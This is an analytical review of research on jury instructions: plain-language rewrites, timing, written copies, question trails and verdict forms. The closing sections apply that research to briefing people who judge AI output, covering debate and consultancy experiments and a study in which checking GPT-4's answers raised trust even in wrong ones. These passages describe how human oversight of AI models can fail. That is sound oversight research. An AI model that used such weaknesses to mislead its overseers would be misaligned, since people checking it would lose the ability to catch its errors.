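Wiener and colleagues rewrote Missouri's instructions for death penalty cases and tested them in two studies, with 91 and 92 people, but comprehension did not improve. The Scottish review attributes this to the rewrite itself, quoting English and Sales, who criticized the new instruction as "a single, lengthy (52 word) compound sentence" that contained unfamiliar words. Four other studies of death penalty instructions found improvements.

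This explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for supporters of plain language, who can blame any failure on poor drafting. A committee cannot tell whether its rewrite is good before testing it. Wiener and colleagues presumably thought theirs was good until they tested it.

People can still misunderstand instructions written in plain language. Grixoni and Demir (2025), in *Reading or Listening Between the Lines*, gave 60 students instructions that a Utah committee had written in plain language with help from linguists. The students applied them to short scenarios and explained their answers. Some reached the right answer through a wrong reading of the instruction, and many struggled when the scenario was less straightforward. The experiment did not test older instructions for comparison, so it cannot show how much the plain language helped. But it suggests that scores alone can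 overstate how well people understand a plain text.

### Does better understanding change verdicts?

In Severance and Loftus's first experiment, 118 students voted guilty and 98 not guilty, and their verdicts did not differ significantly by which instructions they heard or whether they heard any. If the original instructions had so little influence on verdicts, rewording them might not change verdicts much either. Severance and colleagues later found that rewritten instructions helped jurors understand and apply the law but did not shift their decision criteria.

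A rewrite can change individual verdicts without changing the conviction rate, because the changes can cancel out. A juror who now understands self-defence may switch to acquittal, while another who now understands that intent can be proved may switch to conviction.

Misunderstanding may matter more in sentencing. The Jury Expert's *Assessing the Readability of Capital Pattern Jury Instructions* (2013) reports that, in Wiener's research, people who misunderstood the instructions were much more willing to impose the death penalty. Misunderstanding may have made them harsher, but people who already favoured execution may also have been more likely to misread instructions that limited it.

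The evidence about the language of testimony is more direct. Olivia Bullock asked more than 1,000 people to imagine serving on a jury and gave half of them testimony full of jargon. The others read a plain-language version in which, for example, "defalcations" became "misused funds". According to the University of Florida's *Legal jargon increases guilty verdicts, reduces trust in judicial system* (2026), those who read the jargon voted guilty more often and were less sure of their own performance. Bullock argues that people who struggle with a text feel uneasy and blame the feeling on something around them, in this case the defendant. Testimony is evidence about what happened, so the result does not show that jargon in an instruction would have the same effect.

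### Which kind of simplification matters, and can a text be too simple?

A rewrite usually changes several things at once. Baguley, McKimmie and Masser tried to separate them by comparing 121 instructions from 75 published studies with a total of 12,184 participants. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarises their 2017 analysis. They coded each instruction for five features:

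- how complex its language was
- how complex its legal concepts were
- how much information it contained
- how much of the text was supplementary material around the key principles
- whether people received it in writing

They also coded whether each instruction pointed mainly towards conviction or acquittal. An instruction on the elements of murder, for instance, lists what the prosecution has to prove, while one on insanity describes what would excuse the defendant. If people were applying the instructions, their verdicts should have been harsher when the instruction pointed towards conviction.

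Verdicts followed the instructions more closely when the concepts were simpler and when there was less supplementary text. Simpler language, less information and a written format did not have this effect. The researchers conclude that jurors misunderstand instructions mainly because of difficult legal concepts rather than difficult language.

That conclusion goes further than the analysis allows. Baguley and colleagues measured verdicts, and a juror can understand a clearer instruction and still convict because the evidence is strong. They also compared instructions from different studies, with different trials and participants, whereas Elwork's and Randall's teams compared versions of the same instruction and found that rewriting improved comprehension. Successful rewrites may have simplified the concepts as well as the language. Elwork's team reordered ideas so that each followed from the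 last, which probably made them easier to follow. The safest reading is that plainer words help people understand a text, but people are more likely to act on it if the key rule is also simple and easy to find.

In the same analysis, mock jurors who received less information gave harsher verdicts, regardless of which side the instruction favored. Baguley and colleagues suggest that people with less to consider feel less doubt and more confidence. The comparison is between studies, so those with short instructions may also have differed in other ways, such as the strength of the prosecution's evidence. Still, anyone who shortens a briefing should check whether it makes overseers' judgments harsher.

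Plain instructions need not be short. When Severance and Loftus rewrote the reasonable doubt instruction, it grew from about 125 words to about 210, mainly because they spelled out that the defendant does not have to prove anything and told jurors what to do in each case. People can disagree about whether such additions help or are clutter, and only a test can settle it.

### Do plain words lose legal precision?

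In 1950, the drafters of California's early criminal instructions wrote that an instruction had to state the law correctly "regardless of who is capable of understanding it". They had some reason to worry about accuracy. Severance and colleagues describe a later California case in which an appeal court overturned a murder conviction because of the judge's wording on reasonable doubt. The court listed half a dozen earlier variations that had also gone wrong and complained that well-meant attempts to clarify the phrase had caused confusion.

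Supporters of plain language reply that clarity and precision usually go together. *Answering the Critics of Plain Language*, an essay on legal drafting, argues that the two conflict much less often than lawyers suppose and that a drafter who aims for both will usually improve both. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that 105 American attorneys understood contracts better in plain English and preferred them that way.

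Legally approved wording can be imprecise too. Washington State once copied its statutory definition of "knowledge" into a jury instruction. Under one part of the definition, a person "knows" something if he has information that would lead a reasonable person to believe it. A man who had crashed a stolen car said he had been too sick and sleepy to notice the signs that it was stolen. The state's Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1980 because jurors could have wrongly thought that they had to find knowledge whenever a reasonable person would have known, even if this man had not realised the car was stolen.

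Some plain rewrites, however, appear to change the law. The old Washington instruction on reasonable doubt said that jurors were satisfied beyond a reasonable doubt if they had "an abiding belief in the truth of the charge". Severance and Loftus's version says "if you believe in the truth of the charge". This drops "abiding", which is old-fashioned but was the only word in the sentence that set the standard above ordinary belief. Two legal experts had checked the rewrite, and the trial judges who later reviewed it found it acceptable.

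The Massachusetts rewrite has a similar gap. The old instruction required "an actual belief in the truth" of a claim. The new one says the plaintiff must convince the jurors, but then tells them to decide for the side with the stronger evidence, even if it is only slightly stronger. If the plaintiff has one shaky witness and the defendant has none, jurors following the new wording could find for the plaintiff without believing the claim.

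Everyday words can also have unexpected effects. In 2022 Colorado revised its reasonable doubt instruction to mention a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception* reports an experiment in which 896 people each received one of five instructions. Those who read the Colorado text were significantly more confident of guilt than those who read the same text without the "real possibility" sentence. More than a third of participants thought the phrase meant that the defence had to prove something. Both words are common, so a check for difficult vocabulary would not have found the problem.

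Vlasova and Holmberg (2026) examined nine modal verbs, such as "must" and "should", in the civil jury instructions of Arizona and Utah. They found potential ambiguity only in the negative forms of "may" and "can". For example, "may not" can mean that something is forbidden or that it might not happen.

The precision objection therefore justifies checking a rewrite, but not keeping a text that jurors misunderstand. Severance and Loftus note that neither the Charrows nor Elwork's team, in its 1977 study, formally checked whether the new instructions were legally acceptable. Some of their large gains could have come from leaving out difficult parts of the law. A lawyer's review can catch many such omissions, but the Washington and Colorado texts show why drafters also need to ask readers what they think the new words require.

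### Can language models do the rewriting?

Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, built a system at Google to simplify a text without losing information. One model rewrites the text. Another breaks the original into separate claims, checks for each one in the new version, and gives penalty points for anything missing, added or distorted. A third scores how readable the result is. The researchers used these scores to improve the rewriting prompt over 824 rounds.

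They then tested 31 texts on 4,563 people, none of whom had studied the subject they read about. Readers of the original texts answered 44.3 per cent of five-option questions correctly, while readers of the simplified texts answered 48.2 per cent correctly. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical papers but only 3.5 for legal texts. Readers also became more confident, and confidence rose significantly in more subject areas than accuracy did. That could be a drawback if it makes jurors or overseers overconfident.

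The system used Gemini 1.5 models from 2024, so current models may write better versions. But its scoring method is a weak test for instructions because it gives two penalty points for a lost nuance and four for a factual distortion, then averages the scores over many texts. A rewrite that dropped "abiding" from the Washington instruction would receive only a small penalty, even though the omission could change the standard of proof.

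*Decode the Law* (2026) introduces a collection of more than 6,000 legal passages paired with simplified versions. Zimina-Poirot et al. (2025), in *Towards Clear, Simple and Inclusive Legal Language*, caution that writers simplifying a text have to consider who is addressing whom and for what purpose, as well as the wording. None of these projects tested rewritten instructions on people who then had to reach a verdict.

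Plain wording may not always help models either. In *LegalBench* (2023), GPT-3.5 did better with plain-language prompts than with technical ones on four of five legal tasks, but substantially worse on the fifth.

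## When and in what form should instructions be given?

Experiments generally favour explaining the law before the evidence as well as after it, and giving jurors a written copy. A written copy mainly helps them remember a rule. Turning the rule into a series of questions can help them apply it, but juries sometimes ignore the questions, and the questions can change which side wins.

### How could hearing the rule first help or harm?

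According to the story model, an influential theory of jury decisions, jurors build a narrative from the testimony as they hear it and then choose the verdict that fits it best. A juror who learns only at the end that self-defence depends on what the defendant believed may already have built a story that leaves those beliefs out. For this reason, *Evaluating witness testimony* recommends giving directions before the evidence and using them to train jurors rather than simply warn them. Early directions might also correct a mistaken belief about the law, such as that civil cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, before jurors start to rely on it.

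The main worry about early instructions is that jurors who know the law will pick a side too soon. The American Psychological Association reported that Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo found that students and prospective jurors in mock trials interpreted new information as supporting whichever side they already favoured. *Diverging Decisions?* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which mock jurors did this even after a warning not to, and did it more when they were more confident. But jurors can favour a side early without knowing any law, so an early instruction could just as easily make them slower to pick one.

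Instructing jurors early is also difficult because the judge may not know at the start which issues the evidence will raise. Under Canada's model instructions, quoted in the Scottish Government review, judges may describe the elements of the offence before the evidence but should leave out defences in all but the rarest cases. In New South Wales, the suggested opening directions cover the issues the judge already expects, and jurors get a written list of them.

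### What did the timing experiments find?

In 1979 Kassin and Wrightsman compared mock jurors who were instructed on the burden and standard of proof before the evidence, after it or not at all. Jurors instructed before the evidence convicted less often, while instruction afterwards made little difference. The Scottish Government review sets this experiment aside because it did not test instructions on the law of the particular case. The experiment is still relevant to telling an overseer how much proof to require, although a lower conviction rate does not mean that the verdicts were more accurate.

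Smith tested a fuller set of instructions in 1991. Her 125 participants, who were students and members of the public, watched a two-and-a-half-hour video of a homicide trial. They heard the instructions before the evidence, after it, both times or not at all. She then tested them in several ways, including by having them choose between first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and not guilty in ten new scenarios. Everyone did poorly, but people who heard the law both before and after the evidence did significantly better than those who heard it only afterwards. Hearing it only beforehand had no effect.

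The most successful group in Smith's experiment also heard the instructions twice, and no group heard them twice at the end. The gain could therefore have come from repetition rather than timing. The same problem affects an experiment by Ramirez and colleagues, in which mock jurors remembered a short direction about eyewitnesses better if they heard it before and after the evidence.

Smith found no sign that early instruction led participants to reach verdicts sooner. When she asked them halfway through the trial whether they had formed a view, those who had already heard the law were significantly more likely to say they had not. Bourgeois and colleagues asked a similar question in a civil trial and found that early instruction made jurors no more likely to have taken a side. These are the only two experiments that have tested whether early instruction makes jurors decide too soon, and neither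 found that it does.

Early instruction also seemed to help in ForsterLee and Horowitz's experiment, in which 120 members of the public watched a 70-minute video of a civil trial. The plaintiffs had claims of different strength, so jurors who applied the law correctly should have treated them differently. People who heard the law first distinguished between the plaintiffs better than people who heard it last, and they remembered more of the evidence. They did best if they also took notes. Fitzgerald found a similar benefit for memory in a two-hour civil trial, especially among people aged 55 to 75.

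The memory results have a weakness. Neither experiment included a group that heard the law both before and after the evidence. People who heard it last sat through the instructions between the evidence and the memory test, while the others could take the test straight away. Depending on how long the instructions were, this delay could account for some or all of the difference in memory. The delay is a less convincing explanation for why early instruction helped people tell the plaintiffs apart, because hearing the law more recently should have helped the people who heard it last to apply it.

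Bourgeois, Horowitz and colleagues (1995) report a mixed result on whether early instruction helps jurors tell plaintiffs apart. Among jurors who did not deliberate, those who heard the law first distinguished between the plaintiffs when awarding damages, while those who heard it last did not. The Scottish Government review instead reports that the study found no relationship, and gives it less weight because participants listened to an audiotape rather than watching a video. Bourgeois and colleagues' second study found that early instruction biased jurors towards the plaintiffs when the evidence was technically difficult. Jurors who cannot follow the evidence may rely on what they do understand, which at that point is an outline of the plaintiff's claim.

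The strongest test in real courts comes from Wisconsin, where 29 judges randomly chose which of their trials would include early instructions and which juries would get written copies (Heuer and Penrod 1989, *Instructing Jurors*). The experiment covered 34 civil and 33 criminal trials. In the criminal trials, jurors who heard the relevant law early did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about it, but the difference was only marginally significant. Jurors found early instruction helpful, and the judges did not find it disruptive.

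Jurors in Wisconsin could take the questionnaire home, and on average they completed it 2.1 days after the trial. All of them had time to forget, so the delay could hide a benefit but is unlikely to have created one. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, only the people who heard the law last faced an extra delay, which could make early instruction look better than it was.

Lawyers in a later Tennessee field study supported early instruction almost unanimously, and the state then required judges to explain the relevant legal principles before the evidence. The lawyers' support is weak evidence that jurors understood more. A judge can instruct jurors both early and late, and the evidence for doing both is better than the evidence for either alone. Similarly, a model judge's prompt can put the criteria before or after the material to assess.

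### Do written copies improve understanding?

Jurors with a written copy of the judge's instructions don't have to remember everything the judge said. Researchers have also tested whether the copy helps jurors understand the instructions. In Thomas's experiment, 243 people who had come to court in Winchester for jury service watched an hour-long trial and deliberated for up to 20 minutes. Of those without a written direction on self-defence, 31 per cent correctly answered both of her questions about it, compared with 48 per cent of those who had one. That is a large improvement, but more than half of the jurors with the written direction still got at least one question wrong.

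Semmler and Brewer also found that a written summary helped people understand self-defence. Their 234 participants heard a 700-word account of a case and a recording of a judge explaining the law for 15 minutes. The benefit is unsurprising, since few people could remember that much legal explanation after hearing it once.

Ede and Goodman-Delahunty showed 183 Australians an hour-long trial and gave each person a written summary of the judge's directions, a route to verdict or no aid. People with the written summary did best on simple questions about the law. On questions that required them to understand the law more deeply or apply it, they did no better than people with no aid. The researchers suggest that reading the text as well as hearing it made correct statements easier to recognise without making the law clearer.

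Rose and Ogloff found no benefit from written directions on conspiracy, but they tested only 72 students, and those who read the directions did not also hear them. The directions were fifteen pages long, and comprehension was low in both groups. Reading along did help the people Randall tested in Massachusetts. Her instructions were much shorter, and her participants could read them while they listened. Jurors cannot do this if they receive the text only when they retire to deliberate.

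Results from real trials conflict. Heuer and Penrod found that written copies of the instructions did not improve jurors' understanding, although the delay before the test could have hidden a benefit. Kramer and Koenig gave questionnaires to 600 jurors in Michigan immediately after their criminal trials and found that written copies significantly improved comprehension. The timing of the questionnaires may explain the difference, but the studies also took place in different states with different instructions.

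Written copies have other advantages. Wisconsin jurors said the copies were very helpful for settling disputes about the law, and juries with copies took no longer to deliberate than juries without them. In New Zealand, one jury without a written summary spent time piecing together the elements of the offence from jurors' notes. Arizona jurors used their copies to correct one another.

Giving jurors written instructions can create problems. If only one juror has a copy, that person may dominate the discussion, so the Scottish Government review recommends giving every juror a copy. It also recommends a recording for jurors who have trouble reading. A document can also mislead by omission. In a 2002 Ontario case, the judge gave jurors thirty typed pages that did not mention the presumption of innocence or reasonable doubt. The appeal court criticised this but decided it had not harmed the accused.

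### How does a route to verdict work?

A route to verdict breaks the law into questions that the jury answers in order. New Zealand's judges call it a question trail and use one in most criminal trials. A good example is Courts of New Zealand's *Male assaults female where self-defence is raised (Section 194 Crimes Act 1961)*, a model text about a fictional Mr Smith who slaps a Ms Jones. In simplified form, it asks jurors whether they are sure of six things:

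| | Are you sure that... | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | he is male and she is female? | Not guilty | Go to 2 |
| 2 | he knew she was female? | Not guilty | Go to 3 |
| 3 | he slapped her? | Not guilty | Go to 4 |
| 4 | he was not defending himself, given what he believed was happening? | Go to 5 | Go to 6 |
| 5 | the force was not reasonable, given what he believed? | Not guilty | Go to 6 |
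| 6 | he slapped her on purpose? | Not guilty | Guilty |

Before answering question 4, the jurors have to decide what Mr Smith believed about the situation, including how serious and imminent any attack was and what else he could have done. For example, they may be sure that he slapped Ms Jones but think he may have believed she was about to hit him. They then cannot be sure that he was not defending himself, so they answer no and go to question 5. If they think a slap may have been a reasonable response to the attack he expected, they answer no again and acquit him. If they are sure it was excessive, they go to question 6.

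Questions 4 and 5 contain the sort of negatives that plain-language drafters try to remove, but here they keep the burden of proof on the prosecution. "Was he defending himself?" would be easier to read, but jurors who could not tell would probably answer no, and Mr Smith would lose the benefit of their doubt.

According to Courts of New Zealand's *A guide to the question trails*, the drafters give each element of the offence its own question and put the standard of proof into each question so that jurors keep applying it. They list the "no" answer first to reflect the presumption of innocence. If a definition is relevant to two questions, they print it in full in both. Judges have to adapt the text to each trial and can drop a question only if the defence has expressly conceded the point.

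Yvette Tinsley, who helped to develop the reforms, said in Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* that the aim was to make jurors "purely factfinders". The self-defence example does not quite achieve this. Whether Mr Smith slapped Ms Jones is a question of fact, but jurors must use their own standards to judge whether his response was reasonable.

### Do routes to verdict help jurors apply the law?

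In Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment, people with a route to verdict did significantly better on the complex questions than people with no aid, but about the same on the simple ones. The written summary showed the opposite pattern. If the result holds up, jurors who need to remember the law and apply it should get both aids.

Semmler and Brewer's results were weaker. Their flowchart on self-defence improved people's ability to apply the law, but the improvement was not statistically significant. With new scenarios, it helped only people who had also heard a judge explain the law, so a flowchart probably cannot replace an explanation.

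A larger experiment by Wiener and colleagues had a similar result. They showed 665 people a video of a capital murder trial and its sentencing hearing, then had them deliberate for up to 20 minutes. A route to verdict improved comprehension significantly, but simplified instructions improved it more. Unlike the route, the simplified instructions explained what a mitigating factor was, and breaking a rule into steps does not help much if jurors do not understand one of the steps.

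Other experiments found no benefit. Essex and Goodman-Delahunty tested 236 people on jury service in Sydney, but the case was easy and everyone scored well, so there was little room for improvement. Ogloff tested 545 people, who watched a two-and-a-half-hour trial and deliberated for up to two hours. The researchers watched recordings of the deliberations and saw that few juries were using the route. Dann and colleagues gave twenty juries a series of questions to help them evaluate DNA evidence. Seven juries made some use of them. Two tried to work through all the questions, but both gave up about halfway when they started discussing related evidence.

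The Scottish Government review suggests that juries ignore these aids when the judge's spoken directions do not mention them. That is plausible, but the route helped Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's participants even though the directions they heard did not mention it. This may be because they answered a questionnaire alone, with few distractions, whereas a group arguing about a witness can easily forget the form. In New Zealand, judges build the questions into their summing-up, and appeal courts regard this combination as best practice, as Courts of New Zealand's *Question Trails* explains.

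Researchers from Australia and New Zealand have since run a larger project. *Asking the right questions* (Spivak, 2017) compared standard, plain-language, checklist and fact-based instructions, using 1,007 people called for jury service in Victoria. Fact-based instructions are a type of route to verdict whose questions include the facts of the case. Early results from the project's mock jury study suggested that these instructions improved comprehension, but only after deliberation. Some groups put the questions aside because they could not see how the questions related to what the judge had said.

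In *The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law*, Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues (2020) also studied real trials. They compared 287 jurors from 45 trials in New Zealand, where judges use fact-based instructions, with 176 jurors from 41 trials in Australia, where the judges had used standard ones. The New Zealand jurors did significantly better at applying legal concepts to new scenarios, but the two groups did about equally well at recognising the concepts or putting them in their own words. This fits Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's results, and a comprehension test alone would not have shown the benefit.

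The researchers controlled for the length of the trial, the length and readability of the instructions and the jurors' education, but they did not assign jurors to a country at random, so jurors in the two countries could have differed in other ways. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff used the same trials to check how often the judge agreed with the jury's verdict, and agreement was no higher in New Zealand. Jurors there rated their own understanding more highly, though, and juries that gave higher ratings agreed with the judge more often. The result gives no sign that the questions led to more accurate verdicts, but it does not cancel out the better performance on scenarios, because judges and juries can agree for many reasons.

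A badly designed question trail may do harm. Gillies Goldsmith (2023), in *Question Trails*, gave online participants in the United States a description of an alleged sexual assault, written to push them towards either conviction or acquittal. Some then received a question trail, and others received the text of the law. If the questions kept people focused on what mattered, the slant of the description should have influenced them less. In the first experiment, the group with the trail showed the opposite bias to the other group. In the second, only the group with the trail showed a bias, and in the third neither group did.

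The participants' verdicts tended to depend on whether they thought the accused reasonably believed that the complainant consented. When Gillies Goldsmith asked 50 people to explain their thinking, she found that many treated an honest belief as automatically reasonable. They also had trouble with the idea that someone could be to blame for a genuine mistake. She rewrote the questions to address these misunderstandings, first changing only the language and then changing the structure as well. Both versions produced more guilty verdicts.

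The two rewrites did so for different reasons. The first led more people to decide that the accused had not believed there was consent at all. The second led more people to decide that he had believed it but unreasonably, the distinction they had previously struggled to make. Counting verdicts alone would have made the two versions look equally successful. A test of questions for overseers should therefore record the answer to each question as well as the final judgment.

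Jurors usually like these aids. In a field study by Heuer and Penrod, the few jurors who had a route to verdict felt better informed and more confident that their verdict was correct, especially after long or complex trials. McKay and colleagues tested 92 people on three offences and found that a question trail improved their application of the law for only one, aggravated robbery. *Effectiveness of Question Trails as Jury Decision Aids* (2014) also reports that the trails lowered people's confidence in their decisions for some offences. This may not be bad if the questions made them notice a difficulty they would otherwise have missed.

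### Can the verdict form change who wins?

In most American trials, the jury returns a general verdict, which states who wins. In some civil cases, judges instead ask for a special verdict, in which the jury answers questions about the facts and the judge uses the answers to determine who wins. A jury that follows a route to verdict also answers questions, but it can see which verdict its answers lead to and decides the outcome itself.

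Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether the form matters. Wiggins and Breckler found that mock jurors were equally likely to hold a defendant liable with either form, but awarded more compensation with a special verdict. Sood gave mock jurors in criminal cases a series of questions that led to a final verdict. The questions did not improve their understanding of the law, but made acquittal more common in the first of her experiments.

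Burd and colleagues tested both forms on a fictional defamation case. A maid sued her former employer for telling a potential employer that she might be a thief, after a piece of jewellery went missing and then turned up in his home. In the first experiment, 267 people read a summary and gave a general verdict, a special verdict, or a general verdict with written reasons before or after it. To award damages on the special form, a juror had to find that the employer had made a defamatory statement, that it had injured the maid and that he had acted with malice or reckless disregard for her interests. The juror also had to reject his defence that the statement was true.

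People who used the special form were significantly less likely to find for the maid than people in any other group. Only 35 of the 71 who used it thought she had proved malice or recklessness, so at most 49 per cent of them could have found for her. The overall results imply that at least seven in ten of the others did.

Burd and colleagues suggest that special verdicts may be unfair to plaintiffs, since the case was ambiguous and each side might be expected to win about half the time. But a plaintiff who has to prove several things can fail on any one of them. If she had an independent 50% chance of proving each of three points, she would prove all three only one time in eight. Some people who gave a general verdict may have sided with the maid without being satisfied that her employer was malicious or reckless. If so, the special verdict questions led people to follow the law more closely.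 The experiment cannot settle this, because a balanced case has no obviously correct verdict.

The same effect could appear when overseers judge AI output. Asking whether an answer is acceptable overall would probably give a higher pass rate than asking separately whether it is accurate, complete and safe, and rejecting it if it fails any of these. A change in the pass rate would not show which method was better.

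Burd and colleagues also found that asking people for reasons did not noticeably change their verdicts, whether they wrote the reasons before or after deciding. In an earlier experiment with mock judges, giving reasons first reduced the influence of emotion. The defamation case provoked little emotion, so there may have been little influence to reduce.

In the second experiment, people listened to a longer version of the trial over Zoom and then deliberated. The final sample was 220 jurors in 49 juries. Of the 27 juries that used a special verdict form and had to give reasons, 25 found for the employer, compared with 9 of the 22 juries that gave a general verdict. Part of this large gap may be due to the different rules the juries worked under. A general verdict had to be unanimous within 30 minutes, and 8 of those juries failed to agree. The special form needed only a majority on each question,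 so none of those juries could deadlock.

Excluding deadlocked juries, the maid won 5 of 14 cases with the general form and 2 of 27 with the special form. The difference was still statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few juries. The questions, the written reasons or the majority rule could have caused the difference. Jurors who used the special form were also more confident in their verdicts.

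Seventeen of the 27 juries with the special form answered no to the first question, whether the maid had proved that her employer made a defamatory statement about her. The instructions told juries that answered no to skip the remaining questions. "Defamatory" is a legal term, and a jury that misunderstood it would have ended the case there, without considering whether the employer had harmed her or acted with malice.

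## What is known about instructing people who judge AI output?

Researchers have rarely tested the instructions they give to people who judge AI output. Their experiments usually change what the judges see, such as one argument or two, and keep the rest of the briefing much the same. The experiments still show how researchers have prepared judges, and they reveal two problems a briefing would have to address. Judges are often overconfident, and checking a wrong answer can make them trust it more.

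### How the first debate judges learned their task

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge debates and consultancies on questions about science fiction stories. Only the debaters and consultants could read the stories. Nineteen people took turns in these roles: twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six of the researchers and a master's student with experience of legal argument.

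The researchers told the judges to work out which answer the question's writer had marked as correct. They also explained how the writers had produced the questions, because some were ambiguous or contained mistakes.

Irving and colleagues' original proposal for debate had a stricter rule that judges must vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped it because honest debaters can misread a story, and judges cannot always tell whether someone has lied. Judges usually turned against a debater they caught in an obvious lie anyway. The judges may have started with this rule or developed it during the experiment, so the results do not show whether putting it in the briefing would have changed anything.

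After each round, judges reported how likely they thought each answer was, for example 70 and 30 per cent, and chose whether to continue. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before that deduction, a judge scores almost 0 for giving the correct answer 99 per cent, −1 for 50 per cent and −6.6 for 1 per cent.

Under this rule, judges can expect the best score when they report their honest probabilities. Suppose a judge picks the right answer 88 per cent of the time. Reporting 88 per cent confidence every time would give an average score of −0.53, while reporting 99 per cent would give −0.81. The screen showed judges what they would score if each answer were correct, and a leaderboard ranked their averages. Their hourly pay did not depend on the score.

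After each debate, the judges saw the correct answer and rated how sound their reasoning had been. The group also met regularly to discuss debates and consultancies that had gone wrong.

### Did the scoring and feedback produce good judges?

Judges were right in 84 per cent of human debates and 74 per cent of human consultancies, a significant difference. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78 per cent of debates and 80 per cent of consultancies, which was not a significant difference.

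Judges remained overconfident despite the scoring rule. When judges of human debates were at least 95 per cent confident, they were right 88 per cent of the time. In the other three settings, judges' average scores were below −1, so they would have scored higher by answering 50/50 at the start and stopping. Much of this shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds.

Some judges of human debates made the opposite mistake of stopping too soon. At 90 per cent confidence, another round was worth the scoring penalty if it raised their confidence by only two percentage points. Yet in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. In another 8 per cent, they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds. There were only about two dozen wrong verdicts, so these percentages represent a handful of debates. Michael and colleagues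 suspect that judges were also saving themselves time and effort, which the scoring rule did not include. They suggest requiring another round in both situations, but did not test this.

The effect of the feedback is unknown because every judge received it. By the time the regular meetings began, the group had plenty of experience with human debates, so the meetings focused on consultancy and AI. Judges learned to demand more quotations, ask for the text around them and confront the consultant with the case for the other answer. Consultants learned that they could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer. This coaching could have made consultancy either more or less accurate.

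### Can debate correct a judge's mistaken belief?

The judges in that experiment had no opinion about the stories beforehand, but an overseer may already believe something false about the subject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using ten scientific and technological topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants first said whether they believed, for example, that humans had built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it had funded research into them and given up. They rated their confidence in this choice from 0 to 100.

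Next, they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. The introduction showed which debater supported which statement and included a request to read carefully. Finally, they answered the specific question again.

The researchers recruited people online, told them not to look anything up and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. They balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges started with the false general belief. Five experiments included 507 people, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy.

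In the main debate experiment, accuracy among 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, a significant improvement. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy experiment, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The debate group's improvement is more impressive than its final score. The group started below 50 per cent and reached 57.6 per cent, which is not significantly better than guessing in a group of 92 people. That score is also only nine points above the consultancy group's, a gap that could easily be chance. Most of the gain came from people with the false general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent. Some of them may have become unsure and guessed, which would also move their score towards 50 per cent. Guessing would not explain why people with the true belief improved from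 62 to 70 per cent, but that smaller gain was not significant.

The evidence that these corrections carry over to other questions is weaker still. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They got 58.4 per cent right, compared with 50.6 per cent on the question they had answered before the debate, but the two questions may not have been equally hard. The 58.4 per cent score was not significantly above chance (95 per cent confidence interval, 49 to 67 per cent).

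Carro and colleagues argue that the benefit transfers because this group did about as well as the main debate group. However, the confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 points in the other, so the results are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 after consultancy and from 58 to 68 after debate. After a debate, more confident judgments were still more likely to be right. When the researchers pooled the main debate group with people who later discussed the debate, 61 per cent of judgments were right. Among the 28 per cent of judgments made with a confidence of at least 85, three-quarters were right.

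Discussing a debate did not make people more accurate. After reading one, 127 people talked it over in groups of two to four for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent. The researchers also combined the separate answers of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to confident people. These combined answers were right 65 per cent of the time, up from 46 per cent before the debate.

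The paper's title is too sweeping about weaker models. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent after debate, which was not quite significant, while GPT-5.2's rose significantly from 85 to 90 per cent. Both were still much more accurate than the human judges. Among models told to adopt a false general belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13 to 8 per cent after debate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4 to 20 per cent.

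That prompt instructed the models to answer from the assigned perspective, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory. The human judges had their own beliefs and did not need to adopt a perspective. The different instructions may therefore explain part of the difference between people and models.

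### What happens when judges see the model's answer first?

Overseers often know a model's answer before they start checking it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a third.

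GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants ended up right on 73 or 74 per cent, depending on their group. They would have done about as well by agreeing with it every time. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer whether it was right or wrong, though more so when it was right. One group also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, and experts thought only about 40 per cent of its questions were likely to help.

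Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. A participant who confirmed one detail of GPT-4's reasoning may have taken it as support for the whole answer. But questions that mislead GPT-4 may also mislead a non-expert with a search engine. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to research the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer.

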